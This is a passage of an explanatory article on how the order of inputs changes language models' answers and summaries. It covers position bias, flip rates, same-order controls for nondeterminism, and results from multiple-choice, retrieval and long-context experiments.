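# How the order of inputs changes what language models answer and how they summarise collections of documents

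## What order invariance means and how it is tested

Order invariance means that a language model's output keeps the same content whatever order the input items come in. The opposite, order sensitivity, is a weakness of language models. Rearranging the input can change the content of the output even when the order carries no meaning. Researchers have found this effect in multiple-choice tests, in answers drawn from several documents, in models that judge other models' work and in summaries.

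Suppose a user pastes ten hotel reviews into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The summary includes praise for the location and a warning about noise at night. The user then shuffles the same reviews, asks again, and gets a summary that includes praise for the breakfast but leaves out the noise. The new order may have caused the difference, but the chatbot might have written a different summary even if the order had stayed the same. A single comparison is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

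A prompt is all the text that a user or program sends to a model. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that use other tokens in the text when processing each token. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable one.

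### The definition

A prompt is a single line of tokens, so the ten reviews have to go in one after another, and one of them has to come first. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, start from this mismatch between a set, which has no order, and a sequence, which always has one. On their definition a model is order-invariant if, for any two orders π and π′ of the same items and any output y,

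P(y | items in order π) = P(y | items in order π′)

The equation means that shuffling the items does not change the probability of any possible output. For ten reviews, it must hold across all 3,628,800 possible orders. An ordinary transformer is not guaranteed to satisfy it, because its position encodings and causal mask make its processing of each token depend on the token's position.

That is a demanding standard, and most tests check something weaker. A tester who sees only the output can check whether the answer changes with the order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, use a still weaker condition, that a model's average score over a whole dataset should stay about the same. A model that satisfies the strict equation also meets both weaker conditions (leaving chance aside), but the reverse is not true. For example, a model's confidence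 in the right option might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after a shuffle without any change in its answer. To catch such shifts, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also measure how far the probabilities in each order lie from their average over all orders.

Two answers count as the same only if their content is the same, whatever their letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from a school science test that asks which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. They rotated the options one place at a time until each had appeared at every letter. The small model Phi-3-mini answered "A" all four times, which meant it chose heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. In the three orders it got wrong, it still assigned heat, the correct answer, a probability of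 between 32% and 44%. Because the same letter can stand for different options, testers translate each letter back into its option before comparing answers.

Summaries rarely have the same wording from one run to the next, so researchers need to measure how much of each document's content the summaries retain.

### Where order carries meaning

Order invariance is the wrong requirement for much text, because the order carries information. In a patient's history, it matters whether the rash came before or after the drug. A dialogue makes no sense if the replies precede the questions. A search result's rank is evidence of its relevance, so a model may be right to give the top result more weight. Sometimes the items themselves can carry the information that the order would otherwise provide. If every hotel review includes its date, for example, a model can still tell which complaints are recent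 after the reviews are shuffled.

Less obvious cases appear in standard tests. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, wanted to shuffle sets of images but found that many questions referred to an image by its place in the set. They had to drop 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset, but only 5 of 200 in another.

A model may do badly at some position simply because harder or odder items tend to appear there, so a fair test moves the same items through the positions. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found an example in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Of the 1,140 questions in their sample, 78 had an option such as "all of the above". That option was correct in 41 of them, and in 37 of those 41 it was option D. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each option without seeing the others, so position could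 not affect the result. The model still scored only 77.4% on questions whose answer was D, which looked like position bias. Without the "all of the above" questions, it scored 82.6%.

Cheng and colleagues' rule is to shuffle items only where this leaves the expected answer unchanged, and to keep the words inside each item in their original order.

### Position bias and instability

Li and colleagues run such a test by placing the correct option at A in every question, then at B, and so on through the letters. With documents, they move the one that contains the answer to different places among 20. This yields an average accuracy for each position, and the position gap is the distance between the extremes:

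position gap = highest average accuracy at any position − lowest average accuracy at any position

A large position gap means position bias, a systematic advantage for whatever is in a certain position. But order can still affect a model's answers when the gap is zero. For example, a model might answer 100 questions in two orders, one with the correct option first and the other with it last. If it answers 80 correctly in each order but only 70 correctly in both, its gap is zero even though the order changes whether it answers 20 of the questions correctly.

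| | Right in order 2 | Wrong in order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in order 1** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong in order 1** | 10 | 10 |

When the order changes, ten of the 100 questions go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right. Average accuracy stays the same, even though the order affected at least 20 answers. The model may also have switched from one wrong option to another on some of the ten questions it got wrong both times, so between 20% and 30% of its answers changed.

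The point holds even if the changes don't cancel exactly. If a coin toss had decided which order gave the right answer to each of the 20 questions, the two averages would typically differ by four or five points without any bias. McNemar's test, which Hanna and Feng use to compare methods on the same questions, accounts for this by comparing the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. Here both numbers are 10, so there is no sign of bias towards either order. The test is a good way to detect bias, but it can't show whether 20 unstable answers are too many.

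Real models can be much less steady than the invented one. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that reads both images and text, on 191 questions about images, with the answer options in every possible order. Its average accuracy over all orders was 40.27%, close to the 41.36% it scored in the original order. But it answered only 7.33% of the questions correctly in every order, and gave the same answer in every order, right or wrong, on only 17.28%. In one example, the correct answer, Mickey Mouse, stays in second place while the three wrong options trade places, and the model changes its answer to Bugs Bunny. A test that tracks only the position of the correct option would miss the cause of that error.

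A single model can also improve on one of the two problems without improving on the other. Hanna and Feng had Llama-3.1-8B answer MMLU questions directly and, in a separate run, after reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy was much more even across positions, and the standard deviation between them fell from 5.56 points to 0.81. But its answers changed with the order about as often, on 54.74% of questions without reasoning and 53.25% with it, a difference within the margin of error. Measuring only accuracy by position would have wrongly suggested that reasoning made the model insensitive to order.

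Ok and colleagues worked out exactly how bias and instability fit together. Ask each question once per rotation, so that every option visits every letter. If the model sticks to one option, its answers to that question fall once on each letter, perfectly evenly. Only questions with changing answers can make the overall distribution lopsided. It follows that

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers that change

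where the flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes, and unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Imagine one model that changes its answer on 40% of questions and puts 40% of those changing answers on A, with 20% on each other letter. Another changes on only 10% of questions but puts 85% of the changing answers on A, with 5% on each other letter. Both end up giving A 31% of all their answers, and any score based on that total would rate them equally biased. For someone who needs one reliable answer to one question, the model with fewer changes is plainly better.

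### Counting flips

The flip rate deserves a closer look, since it is the most common measure of instability. For K different orders of the same items,

flip rate = number of questions with more than one distinct answer across the K orders ÷ number of questions

A question counts as flipped if even one order produces a different answer, so testing additional orders can raise the flip rate but never lower it. Suppose a model gives one answer to a four-option question in 20 of the 24 possible orders and a different answer in the other four. Although the model is equally unstable however many orders are tested, two orders picked at random have a 29% chance of exposing the disagreement, six have a 71% chance, and all 24 are certain to expose it.

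Measured flip rates rise when more orders are tested. Among the models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 0.377 over the four rotations and 0.472 over the full set. On average, about one in ten questions that looked stable under the rotations flipped under another, equally balanced set of four orders. Paruchuri and colleagues used six orders after finding that three caught most but not all of the flips. A flip rate from a sample of orders is therefore a lower bound on the rate over all orders, and a rate over two orders should not be compared directly with a rate over six.

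The flip rate also depends on the questions in the test. *Maya a1* (2026) notes that ambiguous questions keep the rate above zero for any model. The model in that study changed its answer on 19.7% of English questions and on 36.4% of questions in other languages, where it was close to guessing. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only on identical questions. A low flip rate does not show that the answers are good, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer in every order has a flip rate of zero, as does a summariser that ignores the reviews and always writes the same summary.

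### Repeating the same input

The two hotel summaries could still differ because the chatbot gives varying answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick the most probable token, but this does not reliably prevent such variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return different outputs for the same prompt at temperature 0.

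The same prompt can produce different answers because computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a change in batch size can change how the software groups its additions. This makes the scores for the next token very slightly different. The difference usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, it can determine which one is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. Every later token then builds on a different text. This is more likely to happen in a summary of several hundred tokens than in a one-letter answer, because the summary has more places where two tokens can nearly tie.

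*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a model's output can change with batch size even at temperature 0. Qwen3-8B received one prompt on its own, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. In the batch of 8, its output differed from the original from token 58, while the other three batches reproduced the original exactly. A test of one prompt cannot show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that accuracy varied between them until the calculations used more precise 32-bit numbers. Customers of commercial services normally cannot choose the hardware, batch size or numerical precision, and some cannot choose the temperature either. Paruchuri and colleagues found that the reasoning models of Anthropic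 and OpenAI rejected the temperature setting.

The practical answer is to measure the variation instead of assuming it away. In a same-order control, the tester sends one unchanged input as many times as the reordered test has orders, and subtracts:

excess = flip rate over K orders − flip rate over K runs of one order

Results from two groups show how much the subtraction can affect the findings. Paruchuri and colleagues compared six runs with six orders at temperature 0. Ok and colleagues compared pairs of runs on MMLU questions, so the rows below can be compared within each study but not between them.

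| Test | Same order | Reordered | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paruchuri and colleagues: medical text passages, Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Medical text passages, Gemini-Flash 3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medical images, Gemini-Flash 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Ok and colleagues: MMLU, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.017 | 0.016 | −0.001 |
| MMLU, GPT-6 Luna | 0.168 | 0.210 | 0.042 |
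| MMLU, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.005 |

On the medical passages, more than half of the flip rate would have appeared without any shuffling. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the same request did. GPT-6 Luna gave different answers to two identical requests on about one question in six, so its flip rate of 0.342 over four orders overstates the effect of order.

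In other cases, the noise is negligible. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a second run changed 0.52% of about 1.19 million decisions, whereas swapping the options flipped between 38% and 73% of answers on some small models, far too many to attribute to chance. Testers need a repeat run with the order unchanged to tell how much of a flip rate is noise, but many published flip rates come without one.

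Paruchuri and colleagues present the excess as an estimate, and warn against using it to classify individual flips as due to order or to chance. The subtraction also understates the effect of order, because a question that would flip for both reasons is counted only once. If chance alone flips a share a of the questions, and order alone would independently flip a share b, the reordered test shows a + b − ab. Subtracting a leaves b(1 − a), which is less than b, and the shortfall grows as the model gets noisier. This may be part of the reason why the excess for Gemini-Flash 3 on multiple-choice options was 0.049 at temperature 0 but averaged only 0.022 at higher temperatures.

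When the probabilities are available, a tester can avoid the problem by comparing them directly. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) did so for a model called Jev, using total variation, a distance between two sets of probabilities that runs from 0 to 1. On 30 examples from a question-classification dataset, reordering the categories moved Jev's probabilities by 0.168 on average, while repeating the identical request moved them by 0.042.

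## Moving the correct document or option through every position

Much of the research on position bias builds on a 2023 experiment in *Lost in the Middle*. Liu, Lin and colleagues gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system had picked as the most relevant passages without the answer. The researchers moved the answer passage to different places in the list and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer.

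Accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage came first or last and lower in between, so a graph of accuracy by position looks like a U. The table, taken from the full results in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), gives the percentage of correct replies with 20 passages.

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
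| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth. That left it slightly below the 56.1% it scored from memory, without any passages. Given only the passage containing the answer, it scored 88.3%.

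Claude-1.3's accuracy varies much less with the document's position than GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but its accuracy at the worst position is only 2.1 points higher. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, argue for reporting accuracy at the worst position, because users can't control where a search system will put the document they need. The gap between the best and worst positions can also shrink just because accuracy at the best position falls.

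The distractors came in order of relevance, so favouring the early passages might have been reasonable. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very beginning and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U-shape remained. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although all the models then scored higher.

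"Lost in the Middle" also tested a task that needs almost no understanding of language. The model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the second identifier in a pair when given the first. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared, yet it still lost about four points on the Wikipedia questions when the answer was in the middle.

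Not every model produces a U-shaped curve. In the 2023 experiment, the smallest Llama-2 model did better only when the answer was near the end, while the two larger ones did better when it was near either end. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) moved the answer through every position in a list of ten passages, using 800 of the same questions. A small transformer scored 5.2 points higher with the answer at the start than in the middle, and 7.5 points higher with it at the end. Two state-space models, which carry earlier text forward in a compressed form instead of accessing each token directly, had a similar advantage at the end but none at the start. On 200 questions, changing the prompt template cut the transformer's advantage at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. Each curve therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and changing the prompt's wording can alter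 it as much as changing the model.

### Multiple-choice questions in current models

Li and colleagues ran their option and document tests on eight newer models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. The number before the "B" in a Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters.

For multiple choice they used about 14,000 MMLU questions and tried four prompts. The model either gave its answer directly or reasoned step by step first, and it did each with and without five solved examples in the prompt. These are the position gaps, in percentage points:

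| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

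Qwen3-1.7B had the largest gap, with accuracy falling 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. Without the five examples, its gap was 15.3 points. The examples also widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues point out that the correct letters in a set of examples may be unevenly distributed, and conclude that position bias can come from the prompt as well as the model.

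Without examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and slightly increased DeepSeek-V3.2's. Combined with five examples, it brought the gap below two points in five models, but GPT-5.2 had its largest gap with that prompt.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model has by far the largest average gap over the four prompts, at 20.7 points, but the trend is weak among the other seven. Their averages range from 3.8 to 8.2 points, and Qwen3-32B has the lowest, below both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

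The differences between languages are harder to predict. For these tests, Li and colleagues used 1,425 questions per language from a translated version of MMLU and asked for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples in the prompt.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
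| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Which languages are hard depends on the model. Qwen3-32B has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and 2.6 in Chinese, while GPT-5.2 has a gap of 6.0 in Arabic and 20.8 in Chinese. Only DeepSeek-V4 stays below four points in every language. Anyone planning to use a model in Chinese or Arabic can't rely on a test in English.

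### Twenty documents in current models

For the document test, Li and colleagues followed the 2023 design, placing the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last of 20 documents. They used 500 questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. In English, the gap ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. The average gap across all eight models was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. GPT-5.2, which was so uneven on Chinese multiple-choice questions, had a gap of only 2.7 points on Chinese documents.

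Most of the models still did better with the answer at the beginning or the end, so the U-shape remains but is much shallower. With multiple-choice options, however, models generally did best when the correct option came first.

Some of the difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points and GPT-5.2's 2.1 surely reflects three years of progress, but the two tests also used different kinds of distractors. Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset, whereas the 2023 test used the most relevant passages that a search system could find. Random documents are usually easier to dismiss, so the newer test is probably easier, and nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the improvement comes from that. Small models can still show a deep U on the original kind of test. Ma and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B, an older open model, fell from 62.8% to 51.3% when the answer moved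 from first to fifteenth place among 20 passages.

A gap as small as 2.1 points, or about ten questions in 500, may also be noise. The position gap is the best result minus the worst, so chance can make it positive but never negative. If a model had no position bias but had an independent 50% chance of answering each of 80 questions correctly at each of the five positions, and answered the other 420 consistently, its gap would average about 2.1 points. The result for GPT-5.2 in English is therefore compatible with no position bias, and a same-order control would help to settle the matter.

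### Models that reason at length

A thinking model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues turned on thinking in DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 and found that accuracy varied less with the position of the correct option or document. They describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. On multiple-choice questions, thinking mainly helped DeepSeek-V3.2, because DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already close to even across positions without it.

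To see what thinking had changed, the researchers examined 65 document questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 got right at more positions with thinking than without. In 25 of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 18, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. In the remaining 22, the reason for the improvement was unclear. Much of the improvement seems to come from comparing documents with each other, which a model has less opportunity to do when it answers immediately.

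Large thinking models from other companies also do well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight thinking models, two of them small, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, once with the options in their original order and once shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% and 98.7%. The similar averages are weak evidence that option order doesn't affect its answers, because the correct answers are spread over all the letters in both versions, so a preference for one letter would lower both scores by about the same amount. Stronger evidence is that only five of GPT-5's 1,037 answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

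Small thinking models, however, can be sensitive to the position of the correct option. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science problems. All four had learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, and all did best when the correct option was at A. Moving it, or changing the order of the letters, usually shifted their scores by more than five points. Chance can't explain shifts of that size, because Zhu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at every question, and no score moved by more than 0.7 points when they repeated the whole test in the same order.

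Ku's law test also included one of these four models, which has 7 billion parameters. Shuffling the options barely changed its average score, and its answers were spread evenly over the letters, but shuffling did change whether it was right on 308 of the 1,037 questions. The same model can apparently favour the first option on one set of questions and no option on another. The largest thinking models have been nearly immune to order effects in tests so far, but thinking alone doesn't guarantee this.

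### Longer inputs

Twenty short passages come to about 3,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models accept. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025), who works at Google, tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens. McKinnon planted 20 invented facts, such as Monica's favourite ice cream being honey lavender, at even intervals in the transcript of the television series *Friends*. With thinking switched off, the model had to answer 26 questions about these facts in a single reply. It got all 26 right at each of seven input lengths, the longest of which filled 92% of its context window.

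This result is impressive, but the task was simple. As McKinnon notes, each fact was unique, and nothing else in the transcript competed with or contradicted it. A perfect score leaves no room for a position effect to appear, so it can't rule one out on harder questions. For example, in 2023 Claude-1.3 retrieved random identifiers almost perfectly, but its accuracy on real passages dipped slightly when the relevant one was in the middle.

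Other researchers had looked for the U-shape in inputs of around 100,000 tokens and had not found it. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the effect depended more on how full the context window was than on the number of tokens. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, padding short logic puzzles with irrelevant text until the input filled from 6% to 100% of the window. They placed the text containing the puzzle at the beginning, middle or end of the input.

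The U-shape was clearest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy stayed high for text at the end but dropped for text at the beginning, to the level of the middle or below it. In a nearly full window, the models generally did better the closer the relevant text was to the end. A tester who compares only the beginning and the middle could find a strong primacy effect in a half-empty window but wrongly conclude from a full one that the model has no bias.

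Each puzzle had two questions, one about a fact stated in the text and one that required an inference from it. Llama-3.1-70B got 76% of the inferences right when it had got the stated fact right, and 42% when it hadn't. When the models had found the fact, position affected the inference much less. Most of the position bias in reasoning therefore seems to arise when the model has to find the relevant text.

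How full the window is can't be the whole explanation, however. In the 2023 experiment, 20 passages filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window but only 18% of the 16,000-token version's. If Veseli and colleagues are right, the 4,000-token version should have lost most of the advantage from having the correct passage near the beginning. But the two versions' scores were within 0.3 points of each other at every position, perhaps because the smaller limit was a setting of the service and had little to do with the lengths the model had learned to handle. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't follow the pattern either, at least on easy questions.

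### When more than one document matters

When only the correct item moves and the rest of the prompt stays the same, position is the cause of any change in accuracy larger than chance would explain. Scoring is easy because each question has a known answer. But accuracy is an average over questions, so it can hide changes in individual answers. The test also assumes that only one item matters and that the model should ignore the rest.

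Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, tested models on tasks with ten relevant pieces among many irrelevant ones, such as ten rows to retrieve from a large table or ten entries in a software manual that a program had to use. They first kept the ten pieces together and moved the block from the start of the input to the end. A model with 7 billion parameters did badly when the block was in the middle, but the performance of larger and commercial models varied much less with the block's position, in line with the results for single documents.

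Then they spread the ten pieces out, from directly adjacent to evenly spaced over the whole input. This affected even the commercial models. Their success at writing programs varied by 20–30% with the spacing, and in the retrieval tasks accuracy fell sharply as soon as the pieces moved apart. Increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters had largely removed the weakness in the middle of the input, but larger models were only slightly better at handling widely spaced pieces. A test with only one relevant document could not have revealed the effect of spacing.

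Even here, the model only has to collect ten items from a known list. To summarise ten hotel reviews, it would also have to weigh them against each other. If the first two reviews complain about noise and the other eight praise the quiet, a model may find all ten remarks and still give the complaints too much space because they came first.

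## Answers and verdicts that change when the order changes

To measure how often a new order changes an answer, Paruchuri and colleagues ran an audit called Facet-Probe on 18 models that read both text and images. Six were leading commercial models, and the other twelve have weights that anyone can download. In May 2026 the models answered questions from 12 datasets, each question in six orders, for a total of more than 400,000 trials. One question asked for the title of the film in which Freida Pinto played Usha Vance. Three orders of the same evidence led to three different answers, only one of them correct.

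The audit covered five kinds of reordering. The researchers shuffled answer options, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. For questions that rely on written evidence, they shuffled either short passages in a plain list or whole documents that a search system had ranked. These are the flip rates over six orders, in percent:

| Model | Options | Passages | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images | Average |
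|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| Average of all 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

Even the most consistent model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, changed its answer on 13.4% of questions on average when the input was reordered. More capable models generally changed their answers less often, but a model with a low rate for one kind of reordering did not always have a low rate for another. ChatGPT 5.5 had the lowest rate of all 18 models when answer options were reordered, at 9%, but it changed its answers more often than some small open models when ranked documents were reordered.

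Reordering the passages changed most models' answers more often than reordering the ranked documents did. This may be partly because each question came with three to six passages but sometimes with only two documents, which can appear in just two orders. The researchers repeated those two orders to make up the six trials, so the answers to these questions had fewer chances to change.

Two features of the audit may also have raised the rates for written evidence. Some questions had no answer in the evidence provided, so the model had to guess or rely on memory. The researchers compared short answers as text after standardising them, so "New York" in one order and "New York City" in another might have counted as a changed answer.

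The effect of reordering depended on the task. Paruchuri and colleagues asked the two Gemini models to choose a software tool from a list of descriptions. When the request clearly pointed to one tool, shuffling the descriptions changed none of 200 choices. On harder requests, it changed more than half. Shuffling the solved examples in a prompt changed at most 0.5% of answers to school mathematics problems, but between 32% and 54% of answers to programming tasks, which have many acceptable solutions.

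A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its answer was. Seven models read medical evidence one passage at a time and rated their confidence after each passage. A model that says it is 90% confident has a stated doubt of 10%. The rate at which answers flipped exceeded the model's stated doubt by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

### How many of the flips come from order

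Reordering did not cause all of these flips. On the medical passages, the flip rate in the same-order control was 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 15% for Gemini-Flash 3, compared with 20% and 21% after reordering.

The control at temperature 0 covered only these two models, and the researchers reported it in detail for eight combinations of model and dataset. On the options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, between 51% and 75% of the flip rate was above the control. The excess was much smaller for ranked documents, at 2.4 points for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 2.2 for Gemini-Flash 3. Their flip rates on ranked documents in the main audit were 8% and 13%, so most of those flips would probably have happened without reordering.

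The evidence is less direct for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers sent each order three times to all six commercial models and took the majority answer, which should remove some of the random variation. The flip rates changed by no more than four points, which suggests that random variation is not the main cause. But a majority vote does little when a model is evenly split between two answers, because the majority is then nearly as random as a single answer. The best model's 13.4% therefore measures how often its answer changed over six orders, and order caused only part of that, though how much is unknown.

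### Why average accuracy can stay level

These flip rates seem to conflict with the small position gaps that Li and colleagues found in current models. Much of the conflict disappears once the two measures are put side by side. If K is the number of orders, Ok and colleagues show that

difference in accuracy between any two of the orders ≤ flip rate ≤ K × (1 − average accuracy)

The difference in accuracy between two orders can't exceed the flip rate, because only a question whose answer changes can be right in one order and wrong in the other. Gains and losses can cancel, so the difference is often much smaller than the flip rate. A question whose answer changes must also be wrong in at least one order, so the total number of wrong answers across both orders limits the number of flips.

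Gemini-Pro 3.1 scored about 93% on MMLU-Pro. At that accuracy, up to 42% of the questions could have flipped over six orders, and about 11% did. High accuracy also limited how many answers could change on Ku's law school test, where GPT-5's scores were near-perfect. At most about 26 of its answers could have changed between right and wrong, and five did, so the result is weak evidence about harder questions.

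Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, but all six commercial models in Facet-Probe reasoned before answering and still changed their answers to 9% to 23% of multiple-choice questions when the order changed. Some of those answers would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changed GPT-6.1 Sol's answers no more often than repeating the request did, while Paruchuri and colleagues found that reordering changed the Gemini models' answers clearly more often than repetition did. Both results may be right, since the two groups tested different models on different questions.

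The results for documents are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues asked questions that a single document could answer and recorded whether the model got them right. Facet-Probe counted any change of answer as a flip, and many of its questions required the model to combine several passages. A model could be good at finding one relevant document in any position and still combine several documents differently when their order changes. To compare the results directly, researchers would need to measure both accuracy by position and flips on the same questions, with repeat runs for each model.

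### When the correct document stays in place

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents for a model to read before it answers. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of the other documents matters when the correct document stays first.

They used 1,000 questions from the same collection of Google searches as "Lost in the Middle", with five Wikipedia passages each. The whole input was under 1,000 tokens, so the model did not have to search through a long text. They kept the correct passage in one place, reordered the others and recorded how often reordering led to a wrong answer. For Llama3-8B, the results were as follows:

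| Place of the correct passage | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering led to a wrong answer (%) | 50.8 | 71.4 | 81.9 | 85.5 | 84.4 |

The model did best when the correct passage came first, a primacy effect. Even then, on about half of the questions, it answered wrongly for at least one order of the other passages.

These percentages may overstate the effect of order. One bad arrangement appears to be enough for a question to count, and there are 24 ways to arrange the other four passages. The measure also doesn't seem to exclude questions that the model gets wrong in every order, so part of the 50.8% may be ordinary error. The researchers set the temperature to 0.01 to keep random variation low, but they did not report how much the answers varied when the order stayed the same.

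Average accuracy in the same study changed far less. Zhang and colleagues tested seven modified versions of Llama3-8B on three datasets, and shuffling the passages from their original order lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.7 points. One version, fine-tuned by other researchers to cope with irrelevant passages, lost 3.8 points on the Google questions. Yet reordering could lead it to a wrong answer on 35.5% of questions when the correct passage came first and 88.9% when it came last. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different search systems.

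### Which multiple-choice questions flip

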